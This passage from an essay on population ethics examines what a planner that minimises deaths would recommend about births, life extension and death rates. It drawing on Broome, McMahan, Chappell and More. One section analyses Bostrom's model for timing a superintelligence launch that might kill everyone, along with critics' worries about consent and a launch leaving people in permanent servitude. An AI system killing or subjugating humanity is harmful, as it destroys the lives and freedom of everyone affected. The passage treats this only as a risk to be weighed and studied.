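McMahan's account allows one exception, because he thinks death can be good for someone whose remaining life would be full of suffering. If a planner gave credit for such deaths, a birth could score above zero, but only if the child was likely enough to end up in a state where death would be good for them.

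## Fixing the population, or counting only people who already exist

If only premature or avoidable deaths count, each birth adds less to the total, but a planner can still lower the total by preventing births. A more direct fix would be to require the planner to keep the population at a fixed size or accept a fixed number of births. Alternatively, the planner could count only the deaths of people who already exist, so that preventing a birth would not lower the total.

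### A constant population

In a population of constant size, deaths equal births. If there are N people and they live for e years on average, then

deaths per year = N / e

If the population stayed at 8 billion and everyone lived to 73, about 110 million people would die each year, which is the population divided by the lifespan. If everyone lived to 146, 55 million would die each year. Only 63 million people died in 2025, because the population has grown quickly and is still fairly young. The United Nations expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and to fall only slightly by 2100. StatisticsTimes gives 122.9 million deaths for 2100, or one for every 83 people alive, which is much closer to what the formula implies.

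Fixing the population gives the planner a good reason to keep people alive. Suppose someone murders a thirty-year-old who would have lived for another 48 years. To keep the population constant, her replacement and every later one must be born 48 years earlier. Each place in the population accounts for one death every 73 years on average, so the murder adds about 48/73, or 0.66, of a death to the long-run total. Giving a 71-year-old woman another twenty years lowers the total by 20/73, or 0.27, of a death, whereas it would not change a count of deaths before seventy. The planner also cannot kill everyone, because the population must stay at 8 billion.

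But the planner could also reduce deaths by choosing a smaller population. Four billion people living to 73 have 55 million deaths a year, the same as 8 billion living to 146, and an empty world has none. If the planner could change the population size once, killing half of humanity would add 4 billion deaths at the start and then avoid 55 million a year. After 73 years, total deaths would be the same as if the planner had killed no one, and after that they would be lower.

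Something other than deaths therefore has to determine the population size. An Economist article on population ethics describes a calculation by Noah Scovronick and colleagues of the cost of limiting global warming to two degrees. With 9.7 billion people in 2050, the cost is $481 a year for each person, and with 8.7 billion it is $471. Choosing between a lower cost per person and a billion more people requires a view about how well people should live and whether extra lives matter, which a death count doesn't provide.

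Keeping the number constant may also require coercion. The Republic's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* reports that in more than half of all countries women have fewer than 2.1 children on average, the level that keeps a population constant without migration. The UN expects China to shrink from 1.4 billion people to 633 million by 2100. dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, a German news agency report, says that Nigeria, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo will probably double their populations between 2024 and 2054. If each country had to stay the same size, China would need more births and Nigeria fewer. Cheaper housing and free contraception might be enough, but if they weren't, officials would have to force some women to have children and forbid others from having them.

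Longer lives would make this worse for a while. If a new drug gave everyone now alive another 73 years, hardly anyone would die for decades, so hardly anyone could have a child.

These difficulties arise when a government tries to hold the population constant, but not when a researcher does so on paper to compare two treatments.

### A constant number of births

Suppose the planner must take the number of births as given. If deaths are counted with no end date, the total equals the people alive at the start plus all later births, so fixing births also fixes total deaths. In the earlier example based on UN projections, where births stop at the end of 2100, 17.70 billion people eventually die. That total is the same whether doctors cure cancer next year or a dictator kills a billion people, as long as the survivors have the expected number of children.

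An end date helps only a little, because with births fixed the planner would want as many people as possible to be alive on that date. If the count stops at the end of 2100, killing a sixty-year-old tomorrow doesn't change the total, because she would have died before then anyway.

The planner has to consider when people die to distinguish a cure from a massacre. One way is to hold births fixed and count only deaths before seventy. The planner can then lower the total only by helping more people reach seventy, which is roughly what health ministries already try to do. This is a considerable improvement, although people over seventy still get no help.

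Discounting later deaths also makes it worthwhile to postpone them, and if births are fixed, it no longer rewards preventing births. But Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, gives a strong reason to distrust discounting, which implies that killing thousands in Caesar's Gallic Wars was far worse than killing millions in the Second World War, simply because it happened earlier. Even at 1% a year, one death in Gaul would count as much as roughly 400 million deaths two thousand years later.

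In practice, a planner can seldom hold births constant. The Economist cites a 1981 study by W. Brian Arthur, which found that every 100 people killed on the roads would have had 32 more children, compared with two for every 100 people killed by cancer. Another study found that if unemployment in Europe rose by ten percentage points, every 100 women would have nine fewer children. Speed limits, interest rates and house prices all affect how many people are born. A planner choosing between policies that affect these can ignore the effect on births, but needs a reason for doing so.

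### Ignoring people who might never exist

The usual reason for counting only people who already exist is that morality is about people who exist, and nobody suffers a loss by never being born. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that "we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Zionts and Millum's fallback rule for family planning programmes also counts only the lives of existing people.

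The strictest version counts only people alive today, which seems arbitrary because it leaves out a child who will be born next year whatever anyone does. In *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, McMahan (2013) imagines an existing person and a future person who will both die at sixty, unless an action taken now gives one of them another twenty years. He thinks many people find it equally good to help either. A wider version therefore includes everyone who will exist whatever the planner chooses.

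The wider version counts only people who would exist whichever policy was chosen, and a large policy leaves few such people in later generations. It changes when couples meet and when they conceive, and a child conceived a month later is a different child. After a few generations, there may be hardly anyone who would have existed under both of two policies. For decisions about the next century, the planner would mostly count people alive now and children who will be born soon.

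Both versions stop penalising births in themselves, but they leave the planner indifferent to killing. All 8.3 billion people now alive will die once, so a count of their deaths with no end date is 8.3 billion whatever happens. The planner therefore again has to care when people die. If only deaths before seventy count, killing everyone causes more than 7 billion, one for each person now under seventy. Letting people live out their lives results in about 2.1 billion, on the earlier assumption that a quarter would die early, and the figure does not rise if they have children who also die early. This planner still minimises deaths, but only early deaths among people whose existence does not depend on the choice.

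If everyone stopped having children and humanity died out, such a planner would mind only if the last generation suffered for it. The planner might even risk human extinction to give living people a chance of much longer lives. Narveson thought there was "nothing immoral, or even slightly unbenevolent" about a couple choosing to have no children, and most people would agree. But as The Economist points out, if every couple makes the same choice, the result looks like a catastrophe.

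McMahan accepts that extinction would be bad partly for the last generation, and partly because it would make earlier people's efforts less meaningful. But he thinks these reasons leave out much of what would be bad about it, which is that the world would be without an enormous number of good lives, even though on his view nobody would miss out on them. A planner who counts only existing people cannot take the absence of those lives into account. Benatar and Häyry, who regard voluntary extinction as a good outcome, would not see this as an objection.

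### Deaths in childbirth and care in old age

A birth that is neutral in itself can still affect people who already exist, most directly because pregnancy and childbirth kill some women. WHO's *Maternal mortality* (2025) reports that about 260,000 women died from these causes in 2023, or 197 for every 100,000 live births. HealthDay's *Global maternal mortality ratio reported at 190.5 deaths/100,000 livebirths in 2023* (2026) describes a separate estimate of 240,000. On either estimate, each birth adds about 0.002 deaths among existing people, a five-hundredth of the one death it adds under the plain death count with no end date.

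If births had no other effect, the planner would still want to stop them all. But existing people will need younger people to grow food, maintain power stations and care for them in old age. The demographer Frank Swiaczny told dpa-AFX that automation, artificial intelligence and immigration could partly offset the shortage of workers in ageing societies. Immigration would not help if people everywhere stopped having children.

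A rough comparison suggests that births would save more existing people than they kill. At the current rate, childbirth would kill 13 million women over fifty years, equal to about one in 640 of the people now alive, and the planner would not count the women among them who are not yet born. If a world without children caused early deaths among more than one in 640 existing people, the planner would want births to continue. That many early deaths seems very likely, since after fifty years there would be nobody under fifty to do the work.

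The women who bear the risk often do not get the care. In low-income countries, a fifteen-year-old girl has a 1 in 66 chance of eventually dying from a maternal cause, compared with 1 in 7,933 in high-income countries. WHO's *Maternal mortality in fragile and conflict-affected situations* (2026) estimates that six in ten maternal deaths in 2023 occurred in countries affected by conflict or institutional fragility. A planner who counts only deaths would want the necessary children to be born in rich, peaceful countries.

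Making childbirth safer would serve existing women better than reducing births. WHO considers most maternal deaths preventable. For example, an injection immediately after birth reduces the risk of severe bleeding, but only 73% of women in low-income countries give birth with a trained attendant. WHO also recommends contraception to prevent unintended pregnancies.

### A decision that reverses at birth

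Counting only people who exist anyway also makes the planner's advice change over time. Suppose a clinic has enough of a drug to treat either one man or a pair of twins. The man is 30 and would die at 60 without the drug, or at 80 with it. His neighbours are thinking of having a child, and tests show that they would have twins, who would die at 40 without the drug, or at 75 with it. The planner wants to minimise deaths before 70 among people who exist or will exist anyway. While the twins' existence is undecided, the planner would keep the drug for the man. Once they exist, the planner would give it to them, because that prevents two early deaths instead of one.

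| Plan | Early deaths counted before conception | Early deaths counted after the birth |
|---|---|---|
| No twins, man gets the drug | 0 | – |
| Twins, man gets the drug | 0 | 2 |
| Twins, twins get the drug | 1 | 1 |

Before the twins are conceived, the planner does not mind whether the neighbours have them and reserves the drug for the man. After they are born, the planner gives the drug to the twins instead, even though nobody has learned anything new.

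Broome objects to one kind of discounting for a similar reason. People who discount future events but not past ones judge the same events differently as time passes. So they may do what they think best while knowing they will later think it wrong and want to undo it. Broome finds this "most implausible", and it is no less implausible here.

A planner who sees the reversal coming could prevent it by advising the neighbours not to have the twins, so that the man keeps the drug. The planner is then no longer neutral about births, because the twins' future claim on the drug is a reason to prevent their birth, even though their deaths aren't counted before they exist. The planner will generally oppose births when the new people would take more from existing people than they give, and favour them when they would give more. A binding promise to give the man the drug would avoid this, but the planner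 would then have to let two people die early to save one.

### Broome's neutral range

Broome asks the more basic question of whether adding a person makes the world better or worse. His intuition is that it usually does neither. A life full of suffering would make the world worse, and an extremely good life might make it better, but a wide *neutral range* of lives in between seems to do neither. He tried to defend this view but, The Economist reports, "grudgingly concluded" that he had to give it up.

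He first rules out the explanation that the world is already short of resources. Existing people use resources too, so if that were the reason, people should be pleased when someone dies and spend much less on keeping each other alive.

The simplest reading of "neutral", as "equally good", leads to a contradiction. Suppose worlds A, B and C contain the same four people, each equally well off in all three. A contains nobody else. B also contains a fifth person with a good life, and C contains the same fifth person with a somewhat worse life, still within the neutral range. If adding her is just as good as not adding her, B is as good as A, and A is as good as C, so B is as good as C. But B is better than C, because it is better for her and no worse for anyone else.

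The Economist retells a more familiar case from the philosopher William MacAskill. A woman has a temporary vitamin deficiency. If she conceives now, her child will have migraines later in life, but if she waits, she will have a different child without them. Waiting seems better, but that is hard to explain if adding either child would make the world neither better nor worse.

Broome considers a looser meaning of "neutral", based on options that are too different to rank precisely. A student of Jean-Paul Sartre, for example, had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French forces. Neither option is better, but they are not exactly equal, because a small improvement to one would not make it better than the other. If adding a person is neutral in this sense, B and C can both be neither better nor worse than A, while B is still better than C, without contradiction.

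But this kind of neutrality has a strange effect. Take a man and a woman, and use length of life to stand for how well their lives go. (Broome suggests the man's ages, and the woman's are illustrative.)

| World | The man lives to | The woman lives to |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | never exists |
| B | 80 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 75 |

C is better than B, because the woman gains far more than the man loses. B is not worse than A, because adding her is neutral. So C is not worse than A either. If it were, B, which is worse than C, would also be worse than A. Yet the man loses twenty years in C, and the only other difference from A is the supposedly neutral addition of the woman. A bad change and a neutral change should together make things worse. Broome calls this neutrality *greedy*, because it cancels out the man's loss.

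Broome's main practical example is global warming. He expected it to kill hundreds of thousands of people a year for centuries. But it will also change how many people are ever born, and since each of them may have descendants, that change will probably involve more people than the deaths do. If changes in population are greedily neutral, they could cancel out the badness of even tens of millions of deaths, and global warming would be neither good nor bad overall. The same would be true of almost any tax or road safety law. Broome thinks these conclusions are absurd.

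He concludes that there can be at most one neutral level of wellbeing. In the simplest version of this idea, if a new person's lifetime wellbeing is w and the neutral level is c, adding her changes the value of the world by

w − c

A birth is good if w is above c and bad if w is below c. Counting deaths with no end date instead gives every birth a value of −1, however good the life is.

Choosing c is difficult. If c is very low, a huge population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a small one whose lives are excellent. Derek Parfit, who founded modern population ethics, called this the *repugnant conclusion*. Broome would avoid it by setting c above the level of such lives. But Gustaf Arrhenius objects that a world of hellish lives could then be better than one with many more people just below c. For example, if c is 10, one life at −90 contributes −100, while 101 lives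 at 9 contribute −101 in total.

Accepting a single neutral level would greatly complicate ordinary policy. Governments would have to put a value on the 32 children who would be born for every 100 people saved on the roads, and on those children's descendants. Broome admits that nobody yet knows how to do this properly, or even whether more people would be good.

Broome suggests that some of the original intuition may still hold as a claim about duty. A couple might make the world better by having a child, but do nothing wrong by choosing not to. This view is sensible for couples but less helpful to a planner who has to rank outcomes, unless governments may also ignore the good or harm that comes from changing the population. He thinks that is possible but does not argue for it.

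### Whether being born can benefit a person

McMahan considers the value of a new life to the person who would live it. He assumes that being born cannot be better for her than never existing, because if she had never existed, there would have been nobody to be worse off. But he thinks being born can still be good for her, if the good things in her life outweigh the bad. He calls this a *noncomparative benefit*.

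Such benefits could give people a reason to create someone, which McMahan calls *reason-giving weight*, or they could only make up for the harms in that person's life, which he calls *cancelling weight*. Most people seem to believe that the benefits have cancelling weight but not reason-giving weight. On this view, having a child is permissible because the good in the child's life makes up for the bad, but the only reasons to have one come from other people's interests.

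An objective that only penalises deaths gives the benefits of a life no weight of either kind. Benatar's antinatalism does the same, and McMahan offers a case against it. Suppose that only one of two couples can have birth control. The first couple would have a child who lived for two years in unremitting pain. The second would have a child who lived happily for at least eighty years, but whose ordinary troubles would add up to slightly more harm than the first child's pain. If benefits cannot cancel harms, the second couple should get the birth control. McMahan thinks even Benatar could not really accept this. A plain death count with no end date does only slightly better, since it ranks the two options equally because each child would die once.

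McMahan also argues that the benefits of a life give some reason to create it. His argument begins with a choice between two possible people, one of whom would live happily to eighty and the other to sixty:

1. It is better to create the person who would live to eighty.
2. Suppose that creating nobody is just as good as creating someone who would live to eighty.
3. Then creating nobody is better than creating someone who would live happily to sixty.

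Almost nobody believes the third statement, so McMahan gives up the second. He admits that the argument may fail if "just as good" is imprecise, a response Broome also tried. Even so, it would be odd if an extra twenty years of happy life gave a reason to choose one possible person over another, while a whole life of eighty years gave no reason to create anyone.

If there is a reason to create people, it can conflict with reasons to save existing people. McMahan expects everyone to prefer saving a twenty-year-old who would then live to eighty over creating someone who would live to sixty, though both provide sixty years of life. He therefore suggests that the noncomparative benefits of being created have less weight as reasons than benefits to existing people. But if the choice is between creating someone who would live for eighty years and giving an existing person two more years, any relative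 weight above one-fortieth favours creation. McMahan finds this troubling and has no solution.

### Giving new lives a lower weight

The philosopher Richard Chappell defends an intermediate view that gives new lives some weight, but less than existing ones. In his view, there are two kinds of reason to save a child from malaria, concern for that particular child and the value of having more good life in the world. Only the second applies before a child is conceived, so buying bed nets is better than paying for extra births. Creating a happy person is still good, though nobody has a duty to do it. Chappell leans towards giving new lives about half the weight of existing ones, but could accept anything from 0.2 to 0.8.

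On this view, many weak reasons can add up to a strong one. If everyone now alive has about 48 years left, killing them all would destroy roughly 395 billion years of life. At today's birth rate and life expectancy, each year's births add 9.6 billion more. If those added years count half as much as the years left to people now alive, 82 years of births would matter as much as the remaining lives of everyone on Earth. If they count a fifth as much, it would take about 205 years. Chappell therefore thinks there are overwhelming reasons to prevent human extinction, even if nobody is killed. This assumes that future lives would be good on average, which antinatalists deny.

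Giving new lives a lower weight does not always prevent decisions from reversing. The clinic's drug would give the man 20 more years, or the twins 70 between them. At half weight, the twins' gain counts as 35 years before they are conceived, so the planner would intend from the start to treat them. At a weight of 0.2, it counts as only 14 years, so the planner would promise the drug to the man but give it to the twins once they were born.

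Chappell also considers whether death is bad in itself, apart from the life it cuts short. He thinks it may be, because it thwarts people's plans, but he thinks this harm must be limited. He imagines a society that grows fetuses in artificial wombs, where some would die painlessly almost as soon as they became conscious. If death were terrible in itself, preventing these brief lives might deserve priority over saving existing people or relieving suffering. Chappell doubts that it ever would. He also finds it hard to believe that a happy life, however short, could fail to be worth living just because it ends.

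If he is right, the good in most lives easily outweighs the death that ends them, and a birth can score above zero. Broome and McMahan also allow this because, like Chappell, they value the life itself rather than only minimising deaths. A planner who adopted any of these views would still try to prevent early deaths, because living longer is usually good for people, but would have no general reason to prevent births.

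## Extending life until births no longer add deaths

If people stopped dying, a birth would add nothing to the plain death count, so a planner who minimised deaths would have no reason to prevent births. Early Christians expected resurrection to end death, while advocates of life extension hope that medicine will.

A cure for ageing would not be enough to stop births from adding deaths, because people who stayed young for ever could still drown, catch a new disease or die in a war. The outcome would depend on how those risks changed over thousands of years.

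### A life of 1,400 years

In rich countries, a healthy person in their early twenties has a 0.05% to 0.08% chance of dying in a given year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers what would happen if medicine kept everyone at that risk for life. At 0.07% a year, people would live about 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

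If the yearly risk h never changes, the chance of surviving for t years is about

e^(−ht)

With h = 0.0007, half of all people would die within 990 years, and only about 1 in 1,100 would live to 10,000. If all 8.3 billion people now alive had this risk, the last of them would probably die about 33,000 years from now.

Each birth would therefore still add exactly one death to a count with no end date, but that death would come about twenty times later than it does now. Only planners with shorter horizons would change their advice. If they counted deaths for only a century after each birth, the expected number per birth would fall from about 0.99 to 0.07.

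### The chance of never dying

A person has some chance of living for ever only if the yearly risks of death they face add up to a finite total, H. A constant risk, however small, adds up without limit. When the total is finite, the chance of never dying is e^(−H), so each birth adds 1 − e^(−H) expected deaths.

Suppose instead that the annual risk of death starts at 0.0007 and falls steadily, halving every 1,000 years. Summed over all future years, the risk is 0.0007 × 1,000 / ln 2, or 1.01. A newborn then has a 36% chance of never dying, so each birth adds 0.64 expected deaths if deaths are counted with no end date.

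| Years counted after the birth | Death rates of 2026 | Constant risk of 0.0007 | Risk halves every 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.99 | 0.068 | 0.065 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.503 | 0.396 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.635 |
| No limit | 1 | 1 | 0.636 |

If the risk of death halved every century, each birth would add about 0.10 deaths on average. But the risk can fall for ever and still not fall fast enough to keep anyone alive indefinitely. Suppose it drops to a half of its starting level after 1,000 years, a third after 2,000, a quarter after 3,000 and so on. About 19% of people would then live for 10,000 years and fewer than 1% for a million. Everyone would eventually die, so each birth would still add exactly one death. This would be true even though life expectancy would be infinite, because the few who lived longest would live so long that the average has no limit.

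Any danger that never goes away has the same effect. If the only remaining cause of death were a fatal accident with a one-in-a-million chance each year, people would live for a million years on average, and each birth would still add one death. It is hard to see how anyone could keep reducing every danger towards zero for ever. Bostrom mentions the more radical possibility of copying people's minds onto computers and keeping backups. This might make lives vastly longer, but a large enough disaster could destroy all the copies, and the planner would have to decide whether deleting one copy counted as a death.

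### No births until death is abolished

If the risk of dying is falling, a planner with no end date should postpone births. If the risk halves every 1,000 years, a child born now adds 0.64 expected deaths, one born in 1,000 years adds 0.40, and one born in 10,000 years adds about 0.001. Waiting longer always reduces the deaths a birth adds, and the planner places no value on the lives that waiting prevents, so it would postpone births forever. If death ended completely, births would add no deaths and the planner would be indifferent to whether anyone had children.

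Sterilising everyone and killing everyone lead to the same number of deaths when everyone is bound to die, but not when some people could live forever. If the halving risk applied to all 8.3 billion people alive today, about 3 billion of them would never die, so killing everyone would cause about 3 billion more deaths than sterilising them. The planner would still prefer killing everyone to letting ordinary life go on, because 36 years of births at the current rate would lead to just as many additional deaths.

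No medicine can yet prevent death indefinitely. A planner who thought one might arrive would stop births now and pay for research. Doctors could then lower total deaths even if the count had no end date, which is impossible while every patient eventually dies. But research needs researchers, which gives the planner a reason to allow some births. Ten million extra births would add at most ten million deaths, so they would reduce expected deaths if they raised the chance of abolishing death in time for a billion living people by more than one percentage point.

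If the research failed, humanity would be extinct in about a century. The planner would not object, because 8.3 billion deaths would have been the lowest possible total. A woman of thirty who wanted a child would have to wait for a discovery that might never come, and a twenty-year wait would probably leave her childless.

### Keeping people alive but asleep

People who are alive but unconscious do not add to the death count. Suppose doctors could keep people permanently unconscious in guarded vaults, where their risk of dying was a tenth of the usual level. If the risk halves every 1,000 years, this would reduce the share of people who ever die from 64% to about 10%. The planner would put everyone in the vaults and never wake them, because waking them would only increase their risk of dying.

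Cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after legal death, raises a similar problem. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that there is at least a decent chance that current methods already preserve people well enough, though hardly anyone signs up. Those who sign up want to be alive and well again. But if a preserved person counts as dead only once revival is impossible, the planner would store everyone and never try to revive them, because an attempt might fail.

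Many people would count permanent unconsciousness as death, because a person who will never wake has lost nearly everything that death takes away. Even with this correction, the planner could keep people unconscious almost all the time by waking each of them for one hour every century. Objecting to that requires caring about what people do with their waking hours, which a count of deaths does not measure.

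### Fewer births or more deaths

Supporters of life extension often hear that the world would become overcrowded if people stopped dying. Max More, in *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*, replies that if population growth ever had to slow, people should have fewer children instead of keeping the death rate up. He compares people who raise the objection to a doctor who refuses to cure a child's pneumonia because the child might then run around and step on people's toes. He adds that anyone willing to shorten lives to control the population will struggle to explain why the government shouldn't also execute everyone at seventy.

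The comparison between births and deaths is persuasive. If a law let couples have as many children as they liked but required officials to kill an older person for each birth, most people would rather have fewer births, because only the older person would lose a life. Withholding life-extending treatment from an older person is less bad than killing them, but they lose just as much.

More also argues that long lives matter much less for population growth than large families do. He quotes the biodemographer S. Jay Olshansky's calculation that if Americans became immortal, their population would still grow more slowly than it did in the post-war baby boom. Olshansky put the doubling time at 53 years with 15 births a year per thousand people and 80 years with ten. Simple compound growth gives 47 and 70 years, so he slightly underestimated growth, but his conclusion still holds. Another study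 that More cites modelled Sweden's 2005 population of 9 million as if people stopped ageing at sixty. The population would grow by only 22% over a century, whereas it would shrink by a third if nothing changed.

Over a longer period, More's argument needs a qualification. About two children per couple keeps a population stable when people die, but if nobody died, it would add another generation every few decades without end. With 1.6 children per couple, a generation of 1 billion would eventually have 4 billion descendants, and the population would level off at 5 billion. An immortal population could therefore have children for ever within a fixed space, but only if each generation was smaller than the one before.

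More would not support the planner's ban on births. He denies that the world has too many people, regards each new person as a source of work and ideas, and thinks it unfortunate that populations will soon shrink. Unlike the planner, who would forbid births however much room there was, More would limit them only to prevent real overcrowding, and he suggests doing so through voluntary funding for contraception.

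Preferring longer lives to more lives is harder to justify when both provide the same total happiness. A neutral level like Broome's seems to support the preference. If we measure wellbeing in happy years and set the neutral level at 10, one life of 160 years contributes 150, while two lives of 80 contribute 140. In a 2008 paper on life extension and replacement, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius rejected both this explanation and the idea that an outcome is worse when people are worse off than they could have been, because both have implications he found unacceptable in other cases. Simply counting deaths also favours the single life of 160 years, but it favours a single life of 20 years over two of 80 as well.

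### Risking everyone to end ageing

People who care only about existing lives may also accept an enormous risk in the hope of radically extending those lives. In his 2026 paper, the philosopher Bostrom considers the case of *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people, which might cure ageing but might also kill everyone. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

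In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, the launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If a successful launch only raised the remaining 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom counts years of life, but for someone who counted the deaths of existing people, the acceptable risk would depend on the horizon. With no end date, the gamble would make no difference, because everyone would die either way. Over a century, even a 99% risk would be acceptable, since nearly everyone now alive would otherwise be dead by then. Over ten years, when about 7% of them would die anyway, the highest acceptable risk would be roughly 6%.

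Bostrom then allows the launch to wait while researchers make the technology safer. If the initial risk is p and it falls at a continuous rate r, the best time to launch is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ is the yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40) and m₁ is the risk after a successful one (1/1,400). A zero or negative result means launching immediately.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 95% | Risk left after any wait |
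|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 31 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 3% |

(The paper gives 14.3 years instead of 31 in the first row. A commenter spotted the error, and the formula confirms the correction.)

The last column follows from the first-order condition behind the formula. About 2.5% of the people waiting die each year. If the risk that a launch kills everyone falls by a tenth each year, then in the model, waiting stops being worthwhile once that risk is down to 19%, because another year would reduce it by only about two percentage points.

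A planner concerned with humanity's survival would wait longer, because humanity's yearly risk of extinction from other causes is presumably much lower than an individual's yearly risk of death. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks.

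Other assumptions also change the answer a great deal. In the choice between launching now and never, discounting future years at 3% lowers Bostrom's limit from 97% to about 44%. If life after a successful launch were twice as good, the limit would then rise to about 72%. In more detailed models, he assumes that safety research will go fastest once researchers have a system ready to launch. In these models, the best choice is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. He warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret or military programmes.

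The best timing also depends on who is choosing. Old and sick people have less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch. Bostrom rejects the view that life beyond about seventy adds little. That view would favour a much longer delay, because a launch could deprive the young of years that the old have already had. He argues that people undervalue old age because it currently brings illness and loneliness. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged eighty or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

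Bostrom leaves future generations out of the paper and draws no policy conclusions from the models alone. In the forum discussion, he writes that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, that he picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, and that the 97% figure does not show that such a risk is acceptable.

### What the gamble leaves out

Critics mostly attacked the decision to leave out future people. In the same discussion, Oliver Habryka predicted that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they lived happily until they died. Bostrom replied that governments in practice come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. Both claims can be true, for example on Chappell's view of new lives.

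Another commenter asked whether the approach implies that having ten happy people who never age is vastly better than having ten who have children and die in the usual way. On Bostrom's figures, it does. Over 1,400 years, each group enjoys about 14,000 years of life in total, but the second group's total falls to 400 years if only the original members count.

Even a little concern for later generations lengthens the best wait before launch. One commenter recalculated the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for everyone who might come later. If the extinction risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from eight months to eleven years. The risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%, and those making the sacrifice can still expect about 1,000 years of life.

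In the same model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. A commenter pointed out that most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Yet the survivors could have descendants, so anyone who cares about the future should think Bostrom's gamble is worse. Bostrom answered that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that the plan would make lifespans very unequal. These are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but neither changes the average number of years lived or the expected number of deaths.

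The choice may also be too narrow. Bostrom accepts that if other medical advances were about to cut age-related decline by 90%, it might make sense to wait fifty years for a safer launch, since most people would live to see it. One critic complained that he never estimates how likely such advances are. If they are at all likely, they weaken the case for haste. Another reader worried about a launch that left most people alive in permanent servitude, which would count as a success in a model containing only long lives and early deaths.

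The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk, though he does not require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a ban. He expects most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to a thousand. That is a guess, and people who are already dying might answer differently. Bostrom told another critic that working out the trade-offs can inform a decision no matter who makes it, just as it helps a patient who is considering surgery. Unlike a patient who can refuse surgery, however, nobody could opt out of a launch that killed everyone.

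## Replacing the death count with death rates or years of life

A planner who doesn't expect medicine to abolish death could replace the death count with another measure. Health statisticians often divide deaths by population, charities report how many lives they save, and economists count years of life. None of these measures gets worse with every birth, but a planner who pursued any of them far enough would do things that almost nobody wants.

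### Deaths per thousand people

The *crude death rate* is the number of deaths a year for every 1,000 people. According to Solberg and Gamlund, epidemiologists relied mainly on rates of this kind until the 1940s. In *'Overlapping consensus' on deaths early in life*, a 2015 talk, the philosopher Hilary Greaves quoted Christopher Murray, who helped create the Global Burden of Disease study, on this measure. Murray thought that someone who put the right to life above any right to a better life might choose the crude death rate as the best measure of health.

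Dividing deaths by population changes the effect of a birth, because a new person usually adds to the population for decades before adding a death. In a population of constant size, the death rate is 1 divided by life expectancy, so a planner who wanted a low rate would try to lengthen lives.

But the death rate also depends on the population's age. Qatar has roughly one death a year for every 1,000 people and Japan about 13, although the Japanese live slightly longer on average. Most people in Qatar are foreign workers, who usually leave before they grow old, whereas almost three in ten people in Japan are 65 or over. If the formula for a constant population held in Qatar, life expectancy there would be about a thousand years. If Japan's pensioners moved abroad, its death rate would fall towards Qatar's even if nobody lived any longer.

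The world as a whole can't send anyone abroad, so it can stay young only through births. Suppose everyone lives to exactly L years and the population grows at a steady rate g. The death rate is then

g / (e^(gL) − 1)

The table gives the result as deaths per 1,000 people.

| Growth a year | Everyone lives to 50 | To 73 | To 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1% | 25.4 | 19.3 | 17.6 |
| 0 | 20.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 |
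| 1% | 15.4 | 9.3 | 7.6 |
| 2% | 11.6 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| 3% | 8.6 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

If everyone died at 50 but the population grew by 3% a year, the death rate would be lower than in a constant population where everyone lived to 84. To keep the rate this low, the planner could never let the growth stop. At 3% a year, 8.3 billion people become more than 160 billion in a century. Once they ran out of room, growth would stop, the population would age and the death rate would rise.

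Someone minimising the death rate over just one year would still oppose births, because about 26 in every 1,000 newborns die in their first year, compared with 7.7 in every 1,000 people of all ages. Over twenty years, a newborn's average risk falls to about 2.5 per 1,000 a year, so the same birth lowers the rate. Looking further ahead therefore makes a birth better by this measure, at least until the child grows old, whereas it makes a birth worse under the plain death count.

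Extinction has no clear score under death rates, because there is no population left to divide by. If the planner counted each empty year as zero, killing everyone would produce a rate of 1,000 deaths per 1,000 people in one year and zero in every year after. In a constant population where people live to 73, the annual rates would add up to 1,000 after 73 years, so killing everyone would look better over any longer period.

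Demographers avoid the problem with Qatar by comparing death rates at each age, or by calculating what each country's rate would be if all countries had the same mix of ages. This works well for comparing countries, but it doesn't help a planner decide how many people there should be, because a population of a thousand gets the same score as a population of ten billion with the same risks.

The planner could also divide all the deaths that ever happen by all the years that anyone ever lives. Population growth then no longer affects the result, which is 1 divided by the average lifespan. Minimising it is a version of the *average view*, which ranks outcomes by average wellbeing. *Population Ethics*, an introductory article on a website about utilitarianism, reports that the view has very little support among moral philosophers. On this measure, one person who lives to 85 is better than ten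 billion who live to 84. If the only person in the world were going to die at five, adding a million children who died at six would count as an improvement.

A planner who maximised average lifespan would also discourage births wherever people die younger than average. Each time people in a country with short lifespans stopped having children, the average would rise and another country would fall below it, until only the longest-lived people on Earth were allowed to have children.

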